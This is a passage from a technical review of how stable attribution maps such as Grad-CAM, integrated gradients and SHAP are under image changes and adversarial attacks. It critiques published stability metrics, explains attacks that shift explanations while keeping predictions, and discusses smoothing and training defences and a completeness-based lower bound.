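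The filter checks only the top class, so it keeps a pair even if the network's confidence collapsed. It also discards every pair in which an attack succeeded, so a well-tuned BIM attack on an ordinary network would leave almost nothing to score. Instead of discarding images whose labels changed, *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022) computes Lipschitz ratios for noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded photographs and reports the images with kept and changed labels separately.

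Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used ordinary image changes rather than FGSM or BIM, and they state that their scores do not measure robustness to adversarial attack. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it sideways by 20 pixels, brightened it by half, added Gaussian noise or compressed it as a JPEG of quality 40. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, six times Nur and Sadat's perturbation budget.

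They tested four attribution methods on four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. The roughly 70,000 images came from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CIFAR-10 (very small pictures, which they enlarged). One of the methods, GradientSHAP, is a randomised relative of integrated gradients. For each retained pair they computed SSIM, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index of the top 100 values. These are the ImageNet averages:

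| Method | SSIM | Rank score as printed | Spearman ρ | Top-100 Jaccard | Shared values in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | about 48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | about 11 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | about 7 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | about 13 |

The third and fifth columns of numbers are calculated from the printed ones. FASS rescales Spearman correlation to (ρ + 1)/2, so 0.5 means the two orders are unrelated. The paper labels the printed column as Spearman, but its values must already be rescaled, because the overall FASS scores equal the mean of the three printed components. The 0.60 for integrated gradients is therefore a correlation of about 0.21, which doesn't support Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's description of it as moderate or their claim that the importance ordering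 survives.

Grad-CAM's result still holds after the correction. The overall order of its values hardly changed, with a correlation of about 0.93, but only about half of its top 100 values stayed the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse 7 × 7 grid absorbs local disturbances. This seems right, and it means the high correlation comes from only 49 independent numbers.

In the Aalborg experiment by Muddamsetty and colleagues, the correlation between Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images was 0.41 under FGSM at ε = 0.1, far below the 0.93 in the other study. The attack may have disturbed the maps more than rotation or noise does, but the Aalborg team did not exclude images whose predictions changed, and the two studies may have used different layers or explained different classes.

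### Conflicting retention rates

The paper's retention rates are inconsistent. The highest rates for any combination of network and image collection were 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for shifting, 9.0% for brightening, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG compression. Even a collection with all five of these rates would average only 40.8%, but the paper reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet.

According to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, between 36% and 68% of ImageNet pairs passed the filter after rotation and between 70% and 73% after noise, but fewer than 0.1% passed after any of the other three changes. The 63.3% figure is the average for rotation and noise alone, and the average over all five changes is about 25%.

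The averages for the other two collections do include all five changes. When the same changes are averaged for both collections, predictions are slightly more stable on COCO than on ImageNet, at about 27% against 25% for all five changes and 67% against 63% for rotation and noise. By the figures in its own supplement, the paper is therefore wrong to say that predictions were most stable on ImageNet. Its average for rotation is also wrong. The paper prints 30.9%, but the supplement's values average 49.3%. Setting all four ImageNet values to zero gives the printed figure.

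The paper also states that the smallest retained set had 553 pairs. But 0.1% of 40,000 ImageNet pictures is 40, and 0.1% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures is 10, so many of the sets must have been far smaller.

The near-zero rates are hard to believe. A photograph shifted by 20 pixels still shows almost everything it did before, and a network that changed its answer in 999 out of 1,000 cases would be useless in practice. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the rates to the black border that the shift creates and to compression artefacts. A fault in the image processing seems at least as likely, since the same networks kept about 70% of their predictions under strong noise.

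This leaves only rotation and noise with enough data. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score for both changes on every network and collection, 24 combinations in all, so its first place does not depend on the doubtful conditions. The exact values are less certain, because Grad-CAM's overall score on ImageNet is 0.722 in the paper, while the supplement's averages for the four networks range from 0.790 to 0.829.

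### Alarm at harmless change

FASS compares the map of the original picture with the map of the rotated picture without undoing the rotation, so a map that follows the object perfectly still gets a lower score. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by about 13 pixels, enough to reduce the overlap of a small top region to zero. The finding that rotation destabilises explanations more than noise does is therefore partly an artefact of the measurement. FGSM and BIM do not move objects, so comparisons between clean and attacked maps do not have this problem.

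A low top-100 overlap can be misleading even without rotation. The top 100 are drawn from 150,528 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. If the software copied Grad-CAM's single value per pixel into all three channels, the top 100 values cover only about 33 pixels, while one cell of the 7 × 7 grid covers 1,024. For example, two separate cells might have the values 1 and 0.9, with much lower values around both. If those values swap, the whole top-100 region moves to the other cell, even though the rest of the map is unchanged and someone looking at the heat map would barely notice.

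LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value. With about 100 superpixels per picture, roughly 1,500 values tie for the highest, so the choice of the top 100 depends on the sorting routine.

Top-k overlap can also fall as much for a tiny shift as for a complete relocation. If a map's top 100 pixels form a vertical line along the edge of a mast and the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls from 100% to zero, just as it would if the line moved to the far side of the picture. Spearman correlation has a milder form of the same problem in speckled maps, where neighbouring pixels often swap high and low ranks.

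A locality-aware overlap would count a top pixel as matched if the other map has a top pixel within a small distance. With a tolerance of one pixel in each direction, the shifted mast scores 100% and the relocated one still scores zero. The tolerance also raises the score that unrelated maps reach by chance, so the score is meaningful only when compared with the chance level for that tolerance. If each map's top 5% of pixels are scattered at random, ordinary overlap is about 5%. A tolerance of one pixel raises it to 37%, and two pixels to 72%.

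The right tolerance depends on what the map is for. A shift of one pixel makes no difference to a person who wants to know whether the network relied on the mast, but it may matter in a faithfulness test that removes exactly the highlighted pixels.

### Class activation maps under noise

Comparing regions instead of pixels is another way to tolerate small shifts. In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) divide each clean picture into superpixels and use the same division for its altered versions. They average the map within each superpixel and rank the superpixels, so a shift within a superpixel has no effect.

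They compare the two rankings with *rank-biased overlap*, which measures what share of the first one, two, three and more regions the rankings have in common and gives the early comparisons more weight:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

A_d is the share of the first d regions that the two maps have in common. With p = 0.9, each comparison counts for 10% less than the one before it.

Unlike FASS, the robustness score of Sarkar and colleagues also uses pairs in which the prediction changed. It multiplies *consistency* by *responsiveness*. Consistency is the median overlap for pairs with the same predicted class. Responsiveness is the area under the curve (AUC) of a simple classifier that uses the overlap to separate these pairs from pairs whose class changed. The AUC is 0.5 if the overlap contains no information about the class change and 1 if the separation is perfect. A map that never changes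 therefore has perfect consistency but a responsiveness of only 0.5.

One study tested Grad-CAM and five related methods on ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer, using 1,000 images from each of five datasets. The images were altered with several kinds of noise, blur and JPEG compression, and with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the scores under attack were 0.411 for Grad-CAM++, 0.364 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for Eigen-CAM. Each score combines the three attacks, so the results do not show the effect of FGSM alone.

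Eigen-CAM's maps looked almost the same whether or not the predicted class had changed, while the regions Grad-CAM highlighted visibly shifted with the class. Eigen-CAM's stability is to be expected because it does not use a class score, but a ranking based on stability alone would have placed it above Grad-CAM.

The numbers are harder to interpret than the pictures. If Eigen-CAM's maps hardly changed, its consistency should be near 1, and the AUC would have to be about 0.21 to give the product of 0.211. That is far below chance, and reversing the trained classifier's answers would raise it to 0.79. If the AUC was at least 0.5, consistency was at most 0.42, which does not fit maps that looked nearly identical. One possible cause is that rank-biased overlap is defined as a sum of infinitely many terms. If the software stops adding terms at the last region, identical rankings of ten regions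 score only 0.65.

The product can also give useless maps a high score. If identical rankings score 1, a map that is the same for every picture has a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so its robustness score is 0.5. This is higher than any score in the main results, where the maximum across all methods, networks and alterations is 0.481.

Even high responsiveness would not prove that a map depends on the model's decision. Stronger noise is more likely to change the class and also likely to change the map more. If the calculation pools weak and strong noise, a map that depends only on the amount of noise will appear to respond to the class.

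In most of the results, the type of alteration made little difference to the score. Grad-CAM's score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet stayed between 0.364 and 0.378 for all eight types, from faint blur to adversarial attack. Either the maps behaved alike under such different alterations, or the score is not sensitive enough to tell them apart. Reporting the score's two components separately would help to show which.

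### Random samples and the worst case

Max-sensitivity is defined as a worst case, and finding it requires a search. Most studies instead draw random perturbations within the radius and report the largest change among them. Yeh and colleagues considered this ease of estimation the main attraction of their score. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) describes the same sampling procedure for both max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, the mean change over the samples. The procedure was still in use in 2026. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) says that the largest sampled change captures worst-case instability. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) estimates max-sensitivity from random uniform perturbations in a benchmark of models that read documents.

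Enough random samples will come close to the worst case when there are only a few input features, but with 150,528 inputs they may stay far from it, for much the same reason that perturbations with random signs are much weaker than FGSM's.

For a plain gradient map, a small change η to the image changes the map by approximately Hη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. Suppose the map responds equally strongly to k independent directions in the space of images and not at all to the rest. The worst change of length r lies entirely within those k directions. A random change of the same length spreads over all d input dimensions, and only about r√(k/d) of it falls within the k directions that matter. The worst case is therefore larger than a typical random result by a factor of

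√(d/k)

| Directions that affect the map, k | Worst case relative to a typical random change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 times |
| 100 | 39 times |
| 10,000 | 3.9 times |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 (no gap) |

The size of the gap for a real network depends on how unevenly its curvature is spread over these directions. Random sampling is accurate if every direction matters equally, but very misleading if only a few matter.

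Taking more samples helps little. When only one direction matters, the worst case is about 200 times the largest result from ten random samples, about 110 times the largest from a thousand, and just under 80 times the largest from a million. When 100 directions matter, the results differ from each other by only about 7%, so the worst case is nearly 30 times even the largest result from a million samples.

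An estimate can therefore be very consistent from run to run and still be far too low. The sampled maximum should also lie close to the sampled average, and published figures fit this. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), plain gradients have a max-sensitivity of 1.448 and an average sensitivity of 1.072, while one version of SmoothGrad has 0.735 and 0.600. Saifullah and colleagues found that the two scores ranked their 13 explanation methods similarly. Such agreement may show only that both scores describe a map's response to random noise. The sampled maximum is useful for measuring that response, but it is weak evidence of how much an adversary could change the map.

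FGSM and BIM may not change a map as much as possible, because the direction that raises the loss fastest may not be the one that changes the map most. A large difference between the clean and attacked maps shows that the map is unstable near that image. Even if the difference is small, an attack with the same budget that targets the map itself might change it much more.

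## Attacks that change the explanation and keep the prediction

FGSM and BIM change an image to raise the loss, so any change to the attribution map is a side effect. An attacker who wants to mislead the map's readers would do better to target the map directly and keep the predicted label the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed how to do this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, and Baniecki and Biecek credit them with the first adversarial attack on explanations.

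### BIM with a different goal

The attack keeps BIM's small signed steps and its clipping, but takes the gradient of a function D that measures how far the map has moved, instead of the gradient of the loss:

X_{N+1} = Clip( X_N + α · sign(∇ₓD(X_N)) )

Each step can change the predicted class, so after running all the steps, the attacker discards every image whose predicted class changed and keeps the remaining image with the largest D.

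Ghorbani and colleagues first took absolute values in each map and scaled them to sum to 1. An attack therefore could not succeed by making every value larger or smaller, and had to move importance from some pixels to others. They used three versions of D:

- In the *top-k attack*, D is minus the total importance of the pixels that were originally in the top k, so raising D drains importance from them.
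- In the *mass-centre attack*, D is the distance between the map's centre of mass and its original position. The centre of mass is the average pixel position, weighted by importance.
- In the *targeted attack*, D is the total importance inside a region that the attacker chooses.

One obstacle is that many networks use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. ReLU makes the class score piecewise linear, so within each piece the plain gradient map is constant and the gradient of D is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps with softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU, and then tested the finished images on the original network.

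### How far the maps moved

The attack took 300 steps of half a grey level each on 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. The explanation maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The predicted label stayed the same for every picture, and the network's confidence changed little.

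The baseline perturbation randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel. At ε = 8 grey levels, the original and perturbed maps shared, on average, less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels for all three methods. But the overall shape of the maps hardly changed, because the noise mostly moved importance between nearby pixels. Top-k overlap is a strict measure that drops sharply even when the changes are this local.

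The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered the overlap and the rank correlation by similar amounts, and much further than random noise did. However, the maps looked more changed after the mass-centre attack. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the displacement of the map's centre matched the perceived change better than the overlap or the rank correlation did, though they give no figures for this. Displacement can also miss changes, since importance that spreads equally to the left and right does not move the centre.

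Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack on all three scores, probably because it averages gradients at many points between the baseline and the image, and the attacker has to change a large share of them at once. The attack still worked on it. In one targeted example, an image of a trailer truck kept its label while the maps from all three methods shifted to a cloud above the truck.

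Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked *influence functions*, which explain a prediction through training images instead of pixels, by estimating how much each training image affects the loss on a test image. Only one factor in the formula depends on the test image, so they linearised that factor and took a single step of size ε, as in FGSM. They chose the signs of the step to lower the influence of the three most influential training images.

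They tested this on an Inception v3 network whose last layer they had retrained to tell roses from sunflowers. At ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise had a much smaller effect, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8 at ε = 10. One attacked sunflower image kept its label with higher confidence than before, but the training images given as its explanation were now pink and red roses.

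### The Hessian

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility by approximating how the plain gradient map responds to a small change δ in the image. The map changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score S. A linear score S = w·x has the gradient w everywhere, so its Hessian is zero and no perturbation can change its gradient map.

(This does not hold for methods that multiply the slope by the input. The integrated-gradients map of a linear score gives pixel i the value wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which changes by wᵢδᵢ. That change is usually small, but it needs no curvature.)

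Their simplest curved example is a single unit, S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth function. Its gradient is g′(w·x)w, and to first order the perturbation changes every pixel's attribution by the same proportion:

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

As in FGSM, setting δ = ε · sign(w) gives w·δ its largest value, ε Σ|wᵢ|. If w has a Euclidean length of 1 and all its entries have the same magnitude, Σ|wᵢ| is √d for d inputs. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs and 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528. The CIFAR-10 maps were harder to attack, which fits this account, but the two experiments also used different networks.

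The example is flawed because a single unit's attributions all change by the same proportion. The map gets stronger or weaker but keeps its pattern, and scaling it to sum to 1 removes the change completely. By Ghorbani and colleagues' own measure, an attack therefore cannot change a single unit's explanation.

At least two units are necessary. With S = Σ vⱼ g(wⱼ·x), the gradient map is a mixture of the patterns wⱼ:

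∇S = Σ vⱼ g′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ

A perturbation can change how much each pattern contributes to the explanation. If one pattern lies on a dog's head and another on the grass behind it, weakening the first and strengthening the second moves the highlighted region from the dog to the grass. The score can stay the same because the second unit can make up for what the first one loses.

### Why attacks on the label are a poor probe

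For a single unit, sign(w) is the best direction for changing both the score and its gradient. With several units, the best directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues show this for a two-layer network in which the patterns wⱼ are orthogonal. The score changes fastest along its gradient, which mixes the patterns of all the units. But the gradient map changes fastest along the pattern of just one unit, the one with the largest curvature term, |vⱼ g″(wⱼ·x)| × ‖wⱼ‖².

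If h units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between these directions is 1/√h. With 100 units, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is about 84 degrees. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a trained network and describe the two kinds of fragility as orthogonal.

An invented example with two pixels shows the consequence. Suppose that the predicted class leads its only rival by

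0.4 + 10t₁ + 100t₂²

where t₁ and t₂ are the changes to the two pixels, and that ε = 0.05. The gradient map of the lead is (10, 0) for the unaltered image.

| Attack | t₁ | t₂ | Lead | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | (10, 0) |
| FGSM, aimed at the label | −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 | (10, 0) |
| Aimed at the map | 0 | 0.05 | 0.65 | (10, 10) |

FGSM reverses the decision without changing the map. The other attack makes the second pixel as important as the first and increases the lead. Someone who tested this explanation only with FGSM would conclude it was perfectly stable. BIM would give the same result, because the slope for the second pixel stays at zero.

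Real networks are less clear-cut. In 3,072 dimensions, even two random directions are typically within about a degree of a right angle, so an angle near 90 degrees means only that an attack on the label is not aimed at the map. The attack may still change the map, perhaps considerably, because an FGSM step is too long for the first-order calculation to hold throughout. Ghorbani and colleagues compared their attacks with random noise but not with FGSM, so we cannot tell from their results how much weaker FGSM would have been. The algebra is still enough to show that a map can be easy to move even if FGSM hardly moved it.

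### Curved surfaces

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder task. They wanted the map of one picture to turn into the map of an entirely different one, and they held all of the network's outputs constant instead of just the label. They used gradient descent on the image to minimise

‖M(x′) − M_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

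where g is the network's output and γ sets how much the second term counts.

Dombrowski et al. (2019) tested six attribution methods on VGG-16. For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet pictures so that each picture's attribution map would match that of another randomly chosen picture. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets, while the pictures looked almost the same. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. They also produced a map that spelled out a message saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. The attack also worked on three other networks. However, it doesn't limit the change to a single pixel, so its strength is hard to compare with FGSM's at a given ε.

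All the images that give the predicted class the same output form a surface, and the gradient of that output is perpendicular to the surface at every point. An attack that holds the output constant moves the image along this surface, so the gradient's direction can change only if the surface bends.

With two pixels, the surface is a curve. If the curve is a straight line, the gradient points the same way everywhere along it. If it is part of a circle with radius 0.1, a move of 0.05 along it turns the gradient by half a radian, or about 29 degrees. How sharply the surface bends depends on the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so the direction of the map is especially easy to change where the gradient is small. The single unit's surfaces of constant output are flat, so its gradient keeps the same direction along them.

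Dombrowski and colleagues then prove a limit for networks that use softplus instead of ReLU. Their version of softplus has a parameter β that sets how sharply the function bends:

softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βt))

Its second derivative at t = 0 is β/4, and for very large β it is practically ReLU. As long as the gradient does not become too short, its direction n satisfies

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ βC × d(p, q)

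Here p and q are two images with the same output, d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The bound guarantees that a small β limits what an attacker can do. It gives no guarantee for ReLU networks, but the evidence that they are fragile comes from the experiments, not from the bound.

### A faulty map or an unstable network

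Ghorbani and colleagues warn against concluding from these attacks that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is to each pixel at one particular image. If the map changes a lot between two nearly identical images, then the network's sensitivities changed a lot. Both maps may show those sensitivities correctly, in which case the fragility is in the network.

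For plain gradients this is true by definition. It is less convincing for other methods, because two methods can rank the same networks differently for stability. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three networks that perform almost equally well on chest X-rays. InceptionV3 had the highest stability score with LayerCAM, an IoU of 0.777, but with Grad-CAM++ its score fell by 17.3% and DenseNet201 ranked first. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that integrated gradients resisted their attacks better than plain gradients did on the same network. A jump in the gradient therefore comes from the network, but how much of it appears in the explanation depends on the method.

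The available remedies divide along the same line, because some alter the explanation and others alter the network.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose *β-smoothing*, which keeps ReLU for the prediction but computes the explanation map with softplus and a β of about 1. This undid the manipulation and restored a map close to the original. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if SmoothGrad uses infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a suitable noise distribution. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

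They also tested an attacker who knows about the smoothing and attacks the smoothed map directly. The manipulated maps then resembled their targets less closely, even though the changes to the pictures were at least as visible as before. This is a much better test of a defence than an attack designed for something else. Baniecki and Biecek describe another defence, which averages the maps of several explanation methods. It works because the attacker targeted only one of them, so an attacker who targeted the average might well do better.

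The drawback of smoothing is that the smoothed map describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know roughly which parts of a picture matter. But if the network's function bends sharply near that picture, the smoothed map hides the bend, and an FGSM attacker would use the exact gradient.

### Training networks for steadier maps

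Altering the network usually means adversarial training, which is training it on attacked images. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine this with *feature-map smoothing*. After the network's first block of layers, they blur each feature map slightly, mix the blurred maps together and add the result to the unblurred ones. The blur is meant to remove small, rapid fluctuations that would otherwise carry over into the gradient.

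They support the idea with a bound on how far a single unit's gradient map can move. The bound grows with the unit's curvature and with the square of the length of its weight vector. But a single unit's map can change only in strength, so the bound does not cover importance moving from one part of a picture to another, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

Bhusal and colleagues trained each network in three ways and tested the maps on 1,000 images that all three versions classified correctly. They added random noise that did not change the prediction and measured the SSIM between the maps with and without noise. Adversarial training raised the SSIM, and feature-map smoothing raised it further. Adversarial training also concentrates the maps on fewer pixels, and SSIM tends to be high for sparse maps. This could account for part of the gain on CIFAR-10, but it is a poor explanation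 for ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, where SSIM improved most although the maps became only slightly sparser.

Relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, gave a less favourable picture (lower is better):

| Map and pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
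| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Gradient, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made this score worse in all six rows. Smoothing recovered part of the loss, but ordinary training still had the best value in each row. Bhusal and colleagues' statement that smoothing "restores stability" is too strong for these figures. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, however, another table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would put smoothing ahead of ordinary training. Other filters gave mixed results. A mean or median filter beat ordinary training on ImageNette, but for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, both were worse than adversarial training with no filter.

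Stability scores can worsen even when the maps move less, because they divide the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes a network's class scores steadier, which shrinks the denominator. If the change in the map falls from 1.0 to 0.9 while the change in the class scores falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the ratio rises from 2.0 to about 2.6. The many tiny values in a sparse map can also raise the stability score, because it measures proportional change.

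Among 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, 58% chose the smoothed maps as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the maps from plain adversarial training, and 15% chose those from ordinary training. This preference isn't evidence of stability, because the students saw only maps of unaltered pictures.

Both kinds of training greatly reduced accuracy. On ImageNette, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing added, and under a PGD attack the two networks still got only 12.2% and 13.5% right. Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps only with random noise, not with attacks designed to change them. Their results suggest that training can make maps steadier under ordinary disturbances, but it is still unknown whether it would stop the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues.

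### Security classifiers whose predictions held

Explanations can also change while predictions stay the same in tasks other than image recognition. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) studied classifiers that detect phishing sites and hostile network traffic from tables of features. Analysts use SHAP attributions to decide how to respond to an alert, so a misleading attribution may lead them to investigate the wrong cause even if the alert is correct.

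Two of the classifiers consist of decision trees. A random forest averages many trees, while XGBoost adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked both with ZOO, which estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time and then takes a signed step. They used budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature and summarised the drift in the attributions with a new score, the Explainability Stability Index (ESI):

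ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

D(ε) is the average absolute change in a SHAP value at budget ε. Higher values of ESI are supposed to mean more stable explanations.

| Data | XGBoost accuracy, clean | XGBoost accuracy, mean under ZOO | XGBoost ESI | Random forest ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
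| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

On three of the four data sets, XGBoost's accuracy hardly fell, but its ESI was low throughout. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still distort its explanation.

ZOO's perturbations were effectively random noise for XGBoost. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so a tiny change to one feature usually has no effect, and the estimated gradient whose sign sets ZOO's steps is close to zero. But XGBoost is not robust, since Square Attack, which needs no gradients, cut its mean accuracy on the phishing data to 0.362. The ZOO results show that the explanations drift under small random changes that leave the predictions largely unchanged.

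ESI cannot measure how far explanations drift. Dividing by D(ε_max) removes the size of the drift and leaves only the shape of its curve, as Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge. Suppose one model's drift is 1, 2 and 3 at three evenly spaced budgets, while another's is 0.0090, 0.0095 and 0.0100. The first gets an ESI of 0.50 and the second only about 0.22, although the first model's explanations move 300 times as much at the full budget.

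This happened in the real data. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost had the better ESI (0.176 against 0.093), even though its SHAP values changed by about ten times as much as the random forest's. (The two sets of values are in different units, so even that comparison is rough.)

A low ESI means that most of the drift occurs at the smallest budgets. If ESI is computed with the trapezoidal rule that Rajhans and Khawarey use for their accuracy index, a drift curve that never falls cannot score below 1/18, or 0.056, over the study's ten budgets, which include zero. XGBoost has this minimum score on HIKARI-2021. Its attributions apparently reached their maximum drift at the smallest nonzero budget, a thirtieth of a standard deviation, and stayed there. An explanation that reacts fully to such a small change is fragile in one sense, but the change might be too small for an analyst to notice.

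The ranking of the two classifiers is also uncertain. Across five random seeds, the random forest had the higher ESI all five times on UNSW-NB15, four times each on the phishing data and HIKARI-2021, and three times on NF-ToN-IoT.

Their earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), applied FGSM and PGD to a small neural network. On the phishing data, the features with the steepest gradients also had the largest SHAP drift. This is compatible with the finding that attacks on the label and on the explanation point in different directions, because SHAP values, like integrated gradients, can change even when the model has no curvature. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, so changing the feature by ε changes its SHAP value by ε times the size of the weight,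 and the steepest features drift most.

Reporting several scores at each perturbation strength avoids the main weakness of ESI. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, did this for three models at ε = 0.005, 0.010 and 0.020. As the perturbation grew, the overlap of the top five features, the rank correlation and the cosine similarity all fell for every model, and the total drift rose. Which explanations appeared fragile depended partly on the score. Attributions for hostile traffic changed more in size than those for harmless traffic in all three models, but whether their ranking was less stable depended on the model.

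## What a changed prediction must do to the attributions

An attacker can change an attribution map without changing the prediction, but if the attribution method satisfies completeness, changing the prediction must change at least one class's map. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved a lower bound on the combined change in the maps for the old and new classes in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*.

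### The two-class bound

Suppose an attack turns image x, predicted as class a, into x′, predicted as class b. Let M(x, c) be the map for class c and z_c(x) its score. The ℓ1 distance between two maps, written with double bars and a small 1, is the sum of the absolute differences at all pixels. The two-class discrepancy is the mean of the ℓ1 distances for the two classes:

D = ½ ( ‖M(x, a) − M(x′, a)‖₁ + ‖M(x, b) − M(x′, b)‖₁ )

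If the attributions in every map sum to the class score, then

D ≥ ½ ( z_a(x) − z_b(x) )

The right-hand side is half the classification margin on the clean image. It does not depend on the perturbation budget, so the bound is the same for small and large perturbations, as long as the prediction changes.

The proof starts with the new class. By completeness, the rise in its score equals the sum of the changes in its map, and a sum of changes cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values (the triangle inequality):

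z_b(x′) − z_b(x) = Σᵢ ( M(x′, b)ᵢ − M(x, b)ᵢ ) ≤ ‖M(x′, b) − M(x, b)‖₁

The same argument applies to the fall in the old class's score:

z_a(x) − z_a(x′) ≤ ‖M(x, a) − M(x′, a)‖₁

Adding the two lines and regrouping the scores by image gives

( z_a(x) − z_b(x) ) + ( z_b(x′) − z_a(x′) ) ≤ 2D

The first bracket is the old class's lead before the attack. The second is the new class's lead after it, which cannot be negative because the network now predicts class b. Dropping the second bracket and dividing by two gives the bound.

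Keeping the second bracket gives a stronger bound, which matters for attacks that go well past the decision boundary. D is then at least half the sum of the two leads. When Selvaraju and colleagues' attack turned "boxer" into "airliner", the new class led by about 46, so for a method with completeness D would have to be at least about 23, however small the original class's lead was.

### A four-pixel example

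In this invented example, the attack swaps the maps of the two classes:

| Explained class | Clean map | Attacked map | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old class | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| New class | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Predicted class | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 0 |

The old class's score falls from 6 to 3 and the new class's rises from 3 to 6, so the prediction flips. The original margin is 3, so the bound is 1.5, and D is 3. The stronger version gives exactly 3 because all the changes within each map have the same sign, so the triangle inequality holds with equality. Comparing only the maps for the predicted class before and after the attack would show no difference.

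Real images show a similar effect. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* compares Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After a PGD attack, the map for the predicted class stayed in the same region. The true class's map was strongly distorted, while the wrong class's map became more like the true class's map on the clean image. A second attack, which changes only a few pixels, hardly altered the true class's map and mainly affected the wrong class's. Comparing only the true class's maps would therefore have caught the first attack and largely missed the second. The evidence is a few pictures judged by eye, and Grad-CAM does not generally satisfy completeness, so these results illustrate the example but do not test the bound.

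### Limits of the bound

The bound concerns the total amount of attribution, not its location. All four maps in the example are proportional, since (4, 2, 0, 0) is twice (2, 1, 0, 0). Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 turns them all into (1, 0.5, 0, 0), and keeping the top two pixels selects the same pair in each map. After either step, the two-class discrepancy is zero, so Nur and Sadat's nearly constant scores for thresholded maps do not conflict with the bound.

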